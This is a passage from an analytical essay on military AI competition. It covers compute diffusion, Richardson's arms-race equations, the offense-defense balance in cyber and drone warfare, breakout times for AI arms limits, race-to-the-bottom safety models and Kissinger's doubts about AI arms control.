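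Kaplan's other figures show how much developers can improve a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 predict text almost equally well, with errors of 0.904 and 0.902 on OpenAI's measure, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general index of capability. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. A state that starts from a good open-weight model can skip pretraining and use its compute for the later training, with military tasks in place of commercial ones.

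### Why falling costs also help the leader

It is tempting to conclude that cheaper training evens out the differences between states. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why it may not. They write a model's performance *p* as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money spent on training, *f*ₕ converts money into computing operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions rise over time. This has an access effect, in which more states can afford a given level of performance. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. It also has a performance effect, in which the biggest spender gets more for its money too and reaches new capabilities first.

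Suppose one state spends $1 billion on training and its rival spends $100 million, while efficiency grows sixfold a year. The rival reaches the leader's original level after log 10 / log 6 years, or about 15 months. By then the leader's money still buys ten times as much effective compute as the rival's, so the rival stays about 15 months behind unless it spends more.

Pilz and colleagues note an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody can gain a useful lead at that task. Recognising a tank in clear daylight may be similar, but planning a campaign against an enemy who adapts has no obvious ceiling.

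Sebastian Raschka, a researcher on language models, has measured how long open models take to catch up by looking for the date on which a closed model first scored as well as each major open-weight release. Most releases were two to six months behind. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, K3 was 95 and a model from Amazon was 175, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

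This lag is much shorter than expected from Pilz and colleagues' model. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, a four-month lag would mean that the leaders used only about 1.8 times as much compute as the followers, and the true ratio is probably larger. The researcher Nathan Lambert has called it "surprising" that the closed models' compute advantage did not produce a growing margin, according to 4o4-ai's *my bets on open models mid 2026*. Imitation probably explains part of this, since the followers can skip the leaders' failed experiments and may also be learning from the leaders' outputs.

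The public lag also understates the leaders' actual lead, because their best models are often still unreleased. In the autumn of 2026 the evaluation group METR investigated progress at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that this change is hard to see without the unreleased models. If it continues, companies that keep their best research tools to themselves could widen their lead over everyone else, even while older capabilities spread as quickly as before.

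The lag is also longer for models that an army could easily carry. According to Mozilla figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. A small attack drone carries a much weaker chip than the ones in Mozilla's comparison.

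### What an army cannot download

A factory for the most advanced chips costs around $20 billion and takes about three years or more to build, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's supply of these chips. New power stations and grid connections can take as long. A state that wants to run ten times as many copies of a model therefore has to plan years ahead or outbid other buyers.

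Munitions are no easier to expand. US forces needed at least one weapon for each of the 13,000 targets they hit in Iran, however quickly software found the target. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed with the Pentagon to raise production of its newest Patriot interceptor from about 600 a year to 2,000, over seven years. By contrast, the Pentagon added 40,000 AI agents in seven weeks. Small drones are easier to expand than interceptors but harder than AI agents. Ukrainian firms built around two million in 2024, but each one needs motors, a battery, explosives and, for now, a crew.

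Combat data is also scarce, because only a country at war can collect it. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system, had gathered two million hours of video from drone crews. Developers can use this footage to train models to recognise targets. Ukraine could quickly copy the archive to an ally, but the footage loses value as the enemy changes its vehicles, camouflage and tactics.

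In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues more broadly that commercial AI works well because businesses have plentiful data, many chances to practise and courts to enforce the rules, while wars are rare, confusing and lawless. He cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme, objecting that nobody could test its software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. In Vietnam, for example, programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

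Lindsay expected armed forces to use AI mostly where their work is orderly and resembles business. The heavy use of GenAI.mil for memos and slides supports this. The Iran campaign fits that expectation less well, and Lindsay's joke that war at machine speed will always be ten years away looks dated. But the United States had been collecting intelligence on Iran for decades before the first strike, and a single out-of-date record may have led to the deaths at the school in Minab. Parnas's objection still applies to a first clash between the United States and China, since neither can practise against the real opponent.

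Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (2019) that weapons have become harder to imitate. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships like Britain's *Dreadnought*. China struggled for much longer to match the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive spying, because much of the knowledge needed to build such an aircraft is held by experienced engineers and isn't written in any document a spy could steal. The argument fits jet engines and missiles well, since a spy who steals an engine's drawings still has to learn how to make its blades. Model weights are an exception because they are the finished product. The skill of running the model is also easy to obtain, since vLLM has published the exact commands for starting K3 on several kinds of server. The argument still holds for training a better model and for building any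 aircraft or missile that the model is supposed to control.

Michael Horowitz's work suggests that organisation is often the main limit on a military's use of new technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. Few navies mastered aircraft carriers because they are expensive and require extensive reorganisation. In a 2018 essay on AI and the balance of power, he compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which improve many things but are not weapons themselves. He expected commercial AI to spread quickly, so any advantage would depend on how well each military used it.

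The history of Maven supports him. The 18th Airborne Corps had practised with it for several years before its small targeting cell did so well in exercises. Once the software and procedures existed, the number of users doubled in eight months. Reorganisation is therefore slow the first time, but an armed force that has done it can expand its use of the system quickly. It is harder to tell how many of the new users changed the way they work, because the Pentagon counts accounts more readily than it measures results.

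The table applies these limits to the main military uses of AI. Every use in it also needs chips and power.

| Military use | Cheap to expand | Slow or costly to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Reading and sorting of documents, images and intercepted signals | Satellites, sensors and human sources; analysts who can tell when the software is wrong |
| Target recommendation | Lists of possible targets, each matched with a weapon | Up-to-date records of what is at each location; officers with time to check; bombs and missiles |
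| Cyber operations | Searches for software flaws, and attacks that exploit them | Access to well-guarded networks; knowledge of the enemy's particular equipment |
| Attack drones | Software for navigation and recognising targets, if it fits on the drone's chip | Airframes, batteries and explosives; crews, while drones still need them; recent combat footage |
| Missile defence | Updates to the software that tracks incoming missiles | Radars and interceptors; realistic tests |
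| Planning and logistics | Draft plans and simulated battles | Accurate data on stocks; trucks, ships and fuel; staffs trained to use the plans |
| Office work | Memos, slides and summaries | People to check them |

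## How cheap expansion changes an arms race

Cost has often slowed arms races, because each new ship or missile took money from something else. This limit is weaker for a capability that its owner can copy within an hour. Such a capability also gives states less warning of a broken agreement, lets more competitors enter the race and looks much like civilian computing. Some of its effects calm a race, because defenders can copy software too and a lead that rivals soon match is worth less. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and older weapons. Direct evidence about AI is strongest for cyber operations and weakest for relations between the United States and China, where analysts disagree about whether there is a race at all.

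### Is there an AI arms race?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term for military competition in AI. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) applies a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Wallace argued that in an arms race, two rivals' military spending grows by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a normal 4 or 5 percent, and that their rivalry causes the growth. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent. He sees an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever armed force learns to use AI best.

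Spending on military AI has grown much faster than Wallace's threshold, but Wallace measured whole military budgets, and spending on almost any new technology grows quickly from a small base. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or 31 percent a year. The Belfer Center paper cites estimates that military AI spending worldwide doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The Pentagon's request for 2024 is well below what Bloomberg Government found for 2020, so the estimates count different things. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 was the first to list autonomous systems separately, at $13.4 billion. That was only about 1.4 percent of the total, and most of it was for drones and other vehicles.

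Spending is a poor measure of a capability that is cheap to expand. Wallace's test suits battleships, because a navy that wants twice as many has to pay about twice as much. But adding 40,000 AI agents, as the Pentagon did in seven weeks of 2026, would barely show in a yearly budget.

The clearest sign of a race in 2026 is that the US government has said it is in one. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces, in an AI strategy, to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes his view that in military AI "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do what people intend.

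China's main national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry. According to Transformer, it does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most mental work as well as capable people. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will explore paths towards AGI. Beijing has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. But China does intend to put AI throughout its armed forces. The Belfer Center paper notes that in 2020 China made "intelligentization" an official part of modernising its military by 2035.

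*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Published plans are weak evidence about secret ones, as the Soviet germ weapons programme showed. The lack of a central computing project is better evidence that China is not racing, because a very large data centre is hard to hide.

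Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on the risks of AI, argued in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that talk of a race could create one. He criticizes the idea that two states are racing for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals and keep that position. American companies warn of a Chinese lead, and the warning helps some of them win contracts and avoid regulation. The United States speeds up its AI development and restricts China's supply of chips. China may then decide that the United States wants dominance and accelerate in response, which would seem to prove the warning right. Arbel and Tokson describe this loop as a security dilemma that the language of racing produces.

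*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quoted a similar argument that the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) denied that a race to AGI was under way, though they accepted that some people believed it was. By June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, by contrast, counted two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, with only money and physical limits to slow them (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026).

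Ó hÉigeartaigh's loop is plausible, but the evidence that it has affected Beijing is anecdotal. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones on pursuing AGI, but that may reflect a shortage of chips and money more than a lack of interest. Arms suppliers profit from talk of an arms race, which gives them a motive to exaggerate but doesn't make it false. Both governments are putting AI into their forces, but it is harder to show that each is doing so faster because of the other, as an arms race requires.

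### When cost stops acting as a brake

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race shows why the price of arms matters. Its author, Lewis Fry Richardson, was an English physicist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. He published it in 1939. If *x* is one state's level of arms and *y* is its rival's, then the first state's arms grow at the rate

*x*′ = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

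The number *k* measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival's arms. The number *a* measures how much the cost of the state's own arsenal slows further arming, an effect that grows with the arsenal. The last term, *g*, stands for grievances and ambitions that would lead the state to arm even against an unarmed rival. The rival has a matching equation.

If the two states are identical and *a* is larger than *k*, their arms stop growing at the level *g*/(*a* − *k*), where *ky* + *g* equals *ax*. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and *g* is 1. With a drag of 1, each side settles at 2. With a drag of 0.6, each settles at 10, so cutting the drag by 40 percent multiplies each side's arms by five. With a drag of 0.4, their arms never stop growing. If both sides start with no arms and time is measured in years, each would have about 17 units after 10 years and 64 after 20.

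Lower drag also makes a race more sensitive to hostility. If a quarrel raises *g* by 0.1, each side adds 0.2 units when the drag is 1, but a full unit when the drag is 0.6. Goodwill can have an equally large effect. If *g* is −1 and the drag is 0.4, two states will disarm if each starts with fewer than 10 units, but will race without limit if each starts with more. Cheap arms therefore make early restraint more valuable in this model, because the same goodwill can no longer stop the race once the arsenals are large.

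Copying lowers the drag, *a*, because another copy of a model costs far less than another brigade. An army that keeps adding copies soon runs out of chips and electricity, so the drag rises again, but at a higher level of arms than before. Copying may also raise *k*, which in Richardson's account came from fear. When a rival can imitate a model by studying its answers, the leader's progress adds to the rival's strength even if the rival feels no fear. Arbel and Tokson give a commercial example. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and revealed little about how it worked. The release proved that the approach succeeded, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model.

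Richardson knew that his model was crude, and described it as an account of what people would do "if they did not stop to think". He found that it closely fit the military budgets of the European alliances from 1909 to 1913, but that period gave him only a few yearly changes to test it against. Later researchers who applied such equations to American and Soviet spending often found that each country's reactions to the other's spending were weak or unstable, and that its budget depended heavily on the previous year's.

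Nuclear history only partly supports Richardson's model. President Eisenhower built more nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than armies, as the model would predict. But the American stockpile peaked in 1967 and then shrank, while the Soviet one kept growing for almost two decades. An equation with fixed numbers cannot easily produce that result. Morgenthau's argument explains it more easily, because a state that can retaliate after any attack has less reason to match every new weapon. Richardson's model therefore describes AI best where more always seems useful, as in the search for targets, and worst where armed forces can tell when they have enough.

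### When attackers and defenders both do more

Jervis treated the balance between attack and defence as a feature of a period's weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether it also changes when both sides invest more. They found that growth in investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. This matters for AI because both sides can expand it quickly.

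Their clearest case is the search for software flaws. Suppose that a network has 100 unknown flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *e*. The defender repairs what it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, on average 100*e*(1 − *e*). If both sides make little effort and *e* is 0.1, the attacker can use nine flaws. At 0.5 it can use 25, which is the maximum. At 0.9 the number falls back to nine, because the defender finds nearly all the flaws.

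The same pattern appears in their model of a land invasion. The defender has to spread its troops along a border, while the attacker can mass them at a few places. For example, a border might have ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of troops from each side, and an attacker might need more than twice the defender's strength to break through. If each side has two units, the defender can put only a fifth of a unit at each crossing. The attacker fills two crossings, and 1.2 units get through after losses. If each side has five units, the defender can put half a unit at each crossing, and nobody gets through. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite France's Maginot Line, which did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. They suggest that the German invasion of 1940 would have been harder if both sides had had twice the money.

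Missile attacks are different, because interceptors miss. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target and each side fires ten, two missiles get past on average. If each side fires 100, 20 get past on average. The defender can rarely deploy enough interceptors to block every path, so more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that drone swarms might eventually follow the same pattern as invasions, with large numbers favouring the defender, since defending drones can hover, coordinate and attack several enemies in turn. The war in Ukraine offers some support for this, though for a different reason. Scharre told Rodriguez that troops there could not gather for an assault without drones seeing them, which helped to keep the front lines static. At sea, however, the war favoured cheap attackers. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions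 of dollars on drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions.

Cyber operations are the best test of AI's effect, because more computing power leads fairly directly to finding more flaws. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI would affect each. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders design the network, can watch everything that happens on it, and can set up several barriers. Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and that there is no single answer for cyber conflict as a whole.

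The calculation with 100 flaws depends on two assumptions that favour the defender in the long run. The first is that the number of flaws is fixed, but programmers keep adding new ones, and AI helps them write more software. The second is that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but users take time to install a fix, and the Firefox test with GLM 5.3 showed what an attacker can do in the meantime.

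Many organisations are slow to install security updates. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing them within two weeks. Slow businesses have been fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but AI removes much of that protection. An armed force may keep its own networks secure and still depend on a port or power company that is slow to update.

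Copying could help defenders in one way. If both sides run the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving the attacker fewer that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe also conclude that this overlap favours the defender. Freely available models might therefore make networks safer, provided defenders use them first and install the repairs quickly.

Bono, an economist, has modelled how the two sides respond to each other. In Bono (2026), *The Adversarial Discount*, the probability *q* that an attack succeeds is

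*q* = *q*₀*h* / (*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *δds*))

Here *q*₀ is the probability that an attack succeeds before either side uses AI, *h* is how much AI strengthens the attack, *d* is the defender's investment, *δ* is how well that investment works, and *s* is the quality of the defender's warning signals. The attacker's AI raises *h*, and it also lowers *δ* by learning to evade the defences in place. Suppose that attacks succeed 20 percent of the time without AI. If the defender invests until *δds* is 3, the success rate falls to about 6 percent. If the attacker's AI then doubles *h* and halves *δ*, the rate rises to 17 percent, and the defender loses most of the protection it gained from its investment.

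Unlike Richardson's race, this one always settles under Bono's assumptions, because each side stops when another dollar isn't worth spending. Both sides may still be spending heavily when it settles. Bono also finds that sharing warnings can decide the outcome. If an attack on one system helps the defender recognise attacks on all the others, the attacker gains nothing from having more systems to choose from. But the defence of each system becomes nearly useless as the number of systems grows if the defender's effort is spread thinly and warnings are not shared. This is a reason for states to share warnings with allies, and it might even justify sharing some with rivals about criminals who attack both.

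An arms race may be most dangerous partway through a shift from attacker's advantage to defender's advantage. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model two states choosing how much to arm, and argue that a moderate advantage for attackers is worse than a very large one. When the advantage is very large, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. In the middle range, states need heavy arms to deter each other, and the wars that still happen are large. Because the finding comes from a model, it gives little indication of when AI might bring real rivals into that range.

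### Breaking out of a limit

An agreement to limit arms is safer when a cheat needs longer to gain a useful advantage than the other side needs to notice and respond. Arms controllers call the time the cheat needs its breakout time. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited centrifuges and uranium stocks so that Iran would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb. After the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran expanded its programme, American officials eventually estimated that Iran would need only a week or two.

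A state could break out of a limit on AI faster if the limit applied only to software. Suppose that two states agree to run no more than 100 copies of a model for military planning. An army that already has the weights and suitable chips can start another copy in about half an hour, and can start many at once. If it takes over chips that have been serving civilian customers, it could be far above the limit by the next morning. An inspector who visited once a month would probably miss the whole episode. A limit on the chips themselves would be slower to break, because a new chip factory takes years to build, but it would also restrict civilian users.

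Hidden copies matter more when limits are low. If each side may have 1,000 copies and one secretly adds 500, it has one and a half times as many as its rival. If each may have only ten, the same 500 hidden copies give it 51 times as many. Deep cuts therefore require better inspection than shallow ones, for missiles as much as for software.

Thomas Schelling argued in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (1962) that even if states destroyed all their weapons, they would still know how to make them, so a crisis could start a race to rearm. He thought peace would be fairly secure if a head start brought little advantage, and fragile if it brought victory. Fast breakout can therefore reduce tension when both sides are capable of it. If a state can match a rival's extra copies by the following day, the rival gains little from cheating. But this holds only if the rival cannot do lasting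 damage in the meantime. A day's lead is worth very little in drafting supply plans, but in finding software flaws it could be enough to disable a power grid. No government has yet signed a limit on military AI that would test this reasoning.

### More competitors

Cheap copying lets more states compete, and in Richardson's model, adding states can be enough to make a stable arms race unstable. If *n* identical states each react to all the others, they settle at an arms level of *g*/(*a* − (*n* − 1)*k*). With *g* = *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.2, two states settle at 1.25 and four at 2.5, while six never settle. The model exaggerates the effect because real states have allies and do not arm against everyone.

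Competitors may also take less care when there are more of them. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, makes this argument with a model in which several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone is one minus the winner's level of safety. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

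If the teams know each other's skill, the leader must keep its level of safety at or below its lead divided by the level of enmity to stay ahead. If it chose more safety, the second-place team could win by being reckless and would prefer to. Suppose that skill also ranges from 0 to 1 and enmity is complete. With two teams, the average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster is 67 percent. With five teams, the average lead is one sixth, and the chance is 83 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance from 67 to 42 percent. If skill instead ranges from 0 to 4, so that it matters more than recklessness, the chance for two teams with complete enmity is 23 percent.

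The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about skill can make disaster more likely. If two fully hostile teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, compared with 67 percent when they know both teams' skill. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Openness about skill may therefore not calm a race. Teams might agree to be more careful if they could prove to each other how careful they were being, but the model does not consider this.

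These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team which ignores safety is certain to cause a disaster. It also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, which may not hold if copying is cheap. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, and argues that no government should give up safety for such a short lead. Copying narrows the leader's margin, which encourages recklessness, but it also shrinks the prize, which discourages it. The prize would be large again if AI that improves AI gave the leader a permanent advantage. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this will happen, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

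Armed forces have cut corners under pressure before. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Its managers were short of time and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. The managers were rushing to meet a funding deadline, not to keep up with a foreign rival, so the case shows that haste is dangerous but not that races cause it. Hegseth's statement about imperfect alignment is more direct evidence, because he gave the race as his reason for accepting the risk.

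### Arms that look like civilian computers

Almost every important technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit some of these technologies. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in "Dual Use Deception" (2023). They compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating when the two uses look alike, but if the technology is also deeply integrated, a close look reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. States can usually cope with one of these problems, but when they face both, any inspection thorough enough to trust reveals more than they will accept.

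Uranium centrifuges present only the first problem. The same machines can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, but a country has few enrichment plants, so inspectors can watch them closely without seeing much else. AI presents both problems. The same rack of chips can summarise memos or search for targets, and banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies all use the same kind of rack. To find out what a rack was doing, an inspector would need to see the work itself.

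Vaynman and Volpe tested their argument against past arms control efforts, and it fits the main cases well. States limited missile silos, which have no civilian use, and got inspectors into uranium plants. Germ weapons depend on equipment found throughout medicine and industry, and the ban on them has no inspectors. But there are few past cases, and a scholar who already knows which agreements succeeded may find it easier to classify the technologies in a way that fits the argument.

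Because military and civilian computing look alike, civilian investment can also feed an arms race when nobody is negotiating. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, mostly to serve customers. A cautious planner in Beijing has to consider how those chips could be used in a war, and a planner in Washington has to consider the same about China's chips. In Richardson's terms, each side then reacts to the other's whole computing industry as well as to its army. The planners face the same problem as states in the two of Jervis's worlds where offensive and defensive arms look alike, and the danger is greatest if attack also has the advantage.

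Software also makes it hard to tell who is ahead. Scharre told Rodriguez that governments can count ships and tanks, but without fighting they have no good way to learn whose software for controlling a swarm is better. Rendall and colleagues add that two states may reach different conclusions about the balance of power and both go to war expecting to win. Uncertainty might instead make some leaders more cautious, and no case yet shows which reaction is more common with AI.

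The Cold War shows how bad estimates can affect arming. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was about to have far more long-range missiles than the United States. By September 1961, largely thanks to satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The Kennedy administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Photographs would be less useful for correcting estimates of military AI, because a photograph of a data centre shows roughly how large it is and how much power it uses, but not how good its models are or whether an army is using them.

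## Whether the postwar reasons apply to AI: the argument since 2019

Most of the postwar reasons for restraint apply to AI at least as strongly as they did to the hydrogen bomb. The argument from scarcity is weaker because AI capabilities are easy to expand, although munitions, chips and trained staff still run short. The arguments from ignorance and vanity are stronger. Fear is also a stronger reason to hold back, but a state that holds back will find it harder to prove its restraint to its neighbours. The duty to follow common rules is unchanged, though it is less clear which rule covers software that can do many jobs. These reasons support using AI carefully more than they support not building it, because rivals may overtake a state that holds back alone.

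### Kissinger's doubts, 2019 to 2023

Henry Kissinger helped negotiate the missile limits of 1972 as President Nixon's national security adviser. On 28 February 2019, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the journalist Thomas Friedman asked him whether AI needed rules like those for nuclear weapons. Kissinger replied that arms control had been a "theory of numbers", according to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019). He thought the transparency it required "would be very hard to establish" for AI, and added that "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons". An enemy must know about a missile to be deterred by it, but a secret way into the enemy's network stops being useful once the enemy finds out.

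Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, was more hopeful. He used nuclear history to argue that established norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that communities of experts can start arms control. In the 1960s, for example, American strategists helped persuade their own government, and then Soviet officials, that missile defences were dangerous. But Maas also expected many military AI systems to have accidents that no design can prevent in a complex system, so he thought promises of meaningful human control were largely inadequate. He and Kissinger could both be right, since norms do not always depend on counting weapons.

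Kissinger developed his view in *The Age of AI* (2021), written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They claimed that AI is the first technology to be dual-use, easy to spread and potentially very destructive all at once, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Humanity in the Age of AI*. Railways carried both soldiers and goods and spread widely, but they could not destroy a city. Nuclear technology can, but it needs rare materials and large plants. A government can ban a weapon that has no civilian use, guard a technology that is hard to copy, or ignore one that does little harm, but none of these responses suits AI. The claim that AI is the first such technology goes too far, because microbiology arguably had all three properties by the 1970s, when the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme inside a civilian organisation.

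The three authors wanted limits on military AI only if they were "reciprocal" and "verifiable", according to passages quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Henry Kissinger on the Promise and Threats of AI* (2023). This left them with the problem Kissinger had raised in 2019. He returned to it with the political scientist Graham Allison in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which describes three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Companies lead the development of AI, it is hard to count, and it changes too fast for negotiations that last decades. Kissinger and Allison also wrote that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival, so they expected calls for a pause to fail.

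Kissinger and Allison still thought nuclear history offered useful lessons, because Washington and Moscow had found shared interests, such as keeping the bomb from other states, even while each sought superiority. They urged the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, to agree on guidelines before AI became part of each country's defences. By 2026 that opportunity had partly passed. Both countries were putting AI into their forces, and anyone could download models only months behind the best. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more optimistic and calls nuclear policy a "satisfactory template". But that template depended on counting weapons, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

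### Cheap power and old commitments

Lippmann's rule that a country should keep its commitments within its power has a modern counterpart in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), where Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that restraint is the logical American strategy for the AI era. They start from defensive realism, the view that a state is usually safest with enough power and endangers itself by seeking more. The United States is well protected by its position and nuclear weapons, so they think a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it were large enough to threaten the American homeland. They also expect AI to matter most for the economy. They conclude that Washington should spend less effort trying to deter wars around the world and more on data, chips, energy and supply chains. Europe would take on more of its own defence, and the United States would seek looser partnerships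 with countries that supply chips and minerals.

Lonergan and Jensen propose restraint in commitments rather than capability. The United States would use force less often but build and field more AI. They want lighter regulation and faster AI growth at home. They would also replace some soldiers with machines and some intelligence officers with algorithms, which they think could reduce the defence budget without reducing combat power.

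The two parts of this strategy may conflict. A president can more easily send drones abroad than soldiers, because fewer American families will lose someone. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) expects governments that are unwilling to lose soldiers to replace them with AI systems. If so, the machines that make it possible to bring troops home also remove one reason not to send forces abroad. An America with fewer bases but far more computing power may not reassure China either. Lonergan and Jensen's case for fewer commitments therefore rests on their judgement that the commitments are unnecessary. Scarcity alone would not support it, since a government that can easily expand its power can close Lippmann's gap between commitments and power by adding power, as NSC-68 recommended in 1950.

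A defender of Lippmann could reply that power is as scarce as ever and that only the things limiting it have changed. Niall Ferguson's Hoover Institution paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, gives good evidence for this. It lists limits on the AI race, including chip factories, lithography machines, electricity, a few hundred elite engineers and data scientists, and capital, since companies may need to raise up to $9 trillion over five years. Ferguson adds that the US government has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024. His best example is the war with Iran. AI helped American forces find targets quickly, so they used up munitions quickly, and some of these will take many months to replace. Yet in June 2026 the United States still could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz at an acceptable cost, although Iran had closed it mostly with threats, a few drone strikes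 and mines.

Scarcity is even more obvious for other countries. In *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics*, a 2026 exchange with Lonergan and the political economist Stephen Weymouth, Sarah Godek of the Stimson Center points out that most governments cannot afford their own data centres. They will have to rent American or Chinese ones, and may lose access if relations worsen.

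But only some of the new bottlenecks restrain a state as Lippmann expected. A shortage of munitions does, because a missile fired at Iran cannot be used to defend Taiwan. Chips are different because an army can move them between jobs within the hour. A government can therefore count on the same chips for several possible wars, and will discover that it has promised too much only if two happen at once. Judgement is also scarce, as Lindsay argued in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, but a government that runs out of experienced officers can stop requiring their approval, so the shortage restrains it only if it keeps that requirement.

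### Ignorance and vanity

Kennan's advice to rely on decent methods assumed that a government at least knows how it is acting, which AI makes less certain. Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* quotes a warning from Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher that a state may not know exactly how powerful its own AI weapon is or what the weapon will do in a given situation. A commander who cannot explain why a program ranked one building above another knows less about the army's methods than Kennan assumed.

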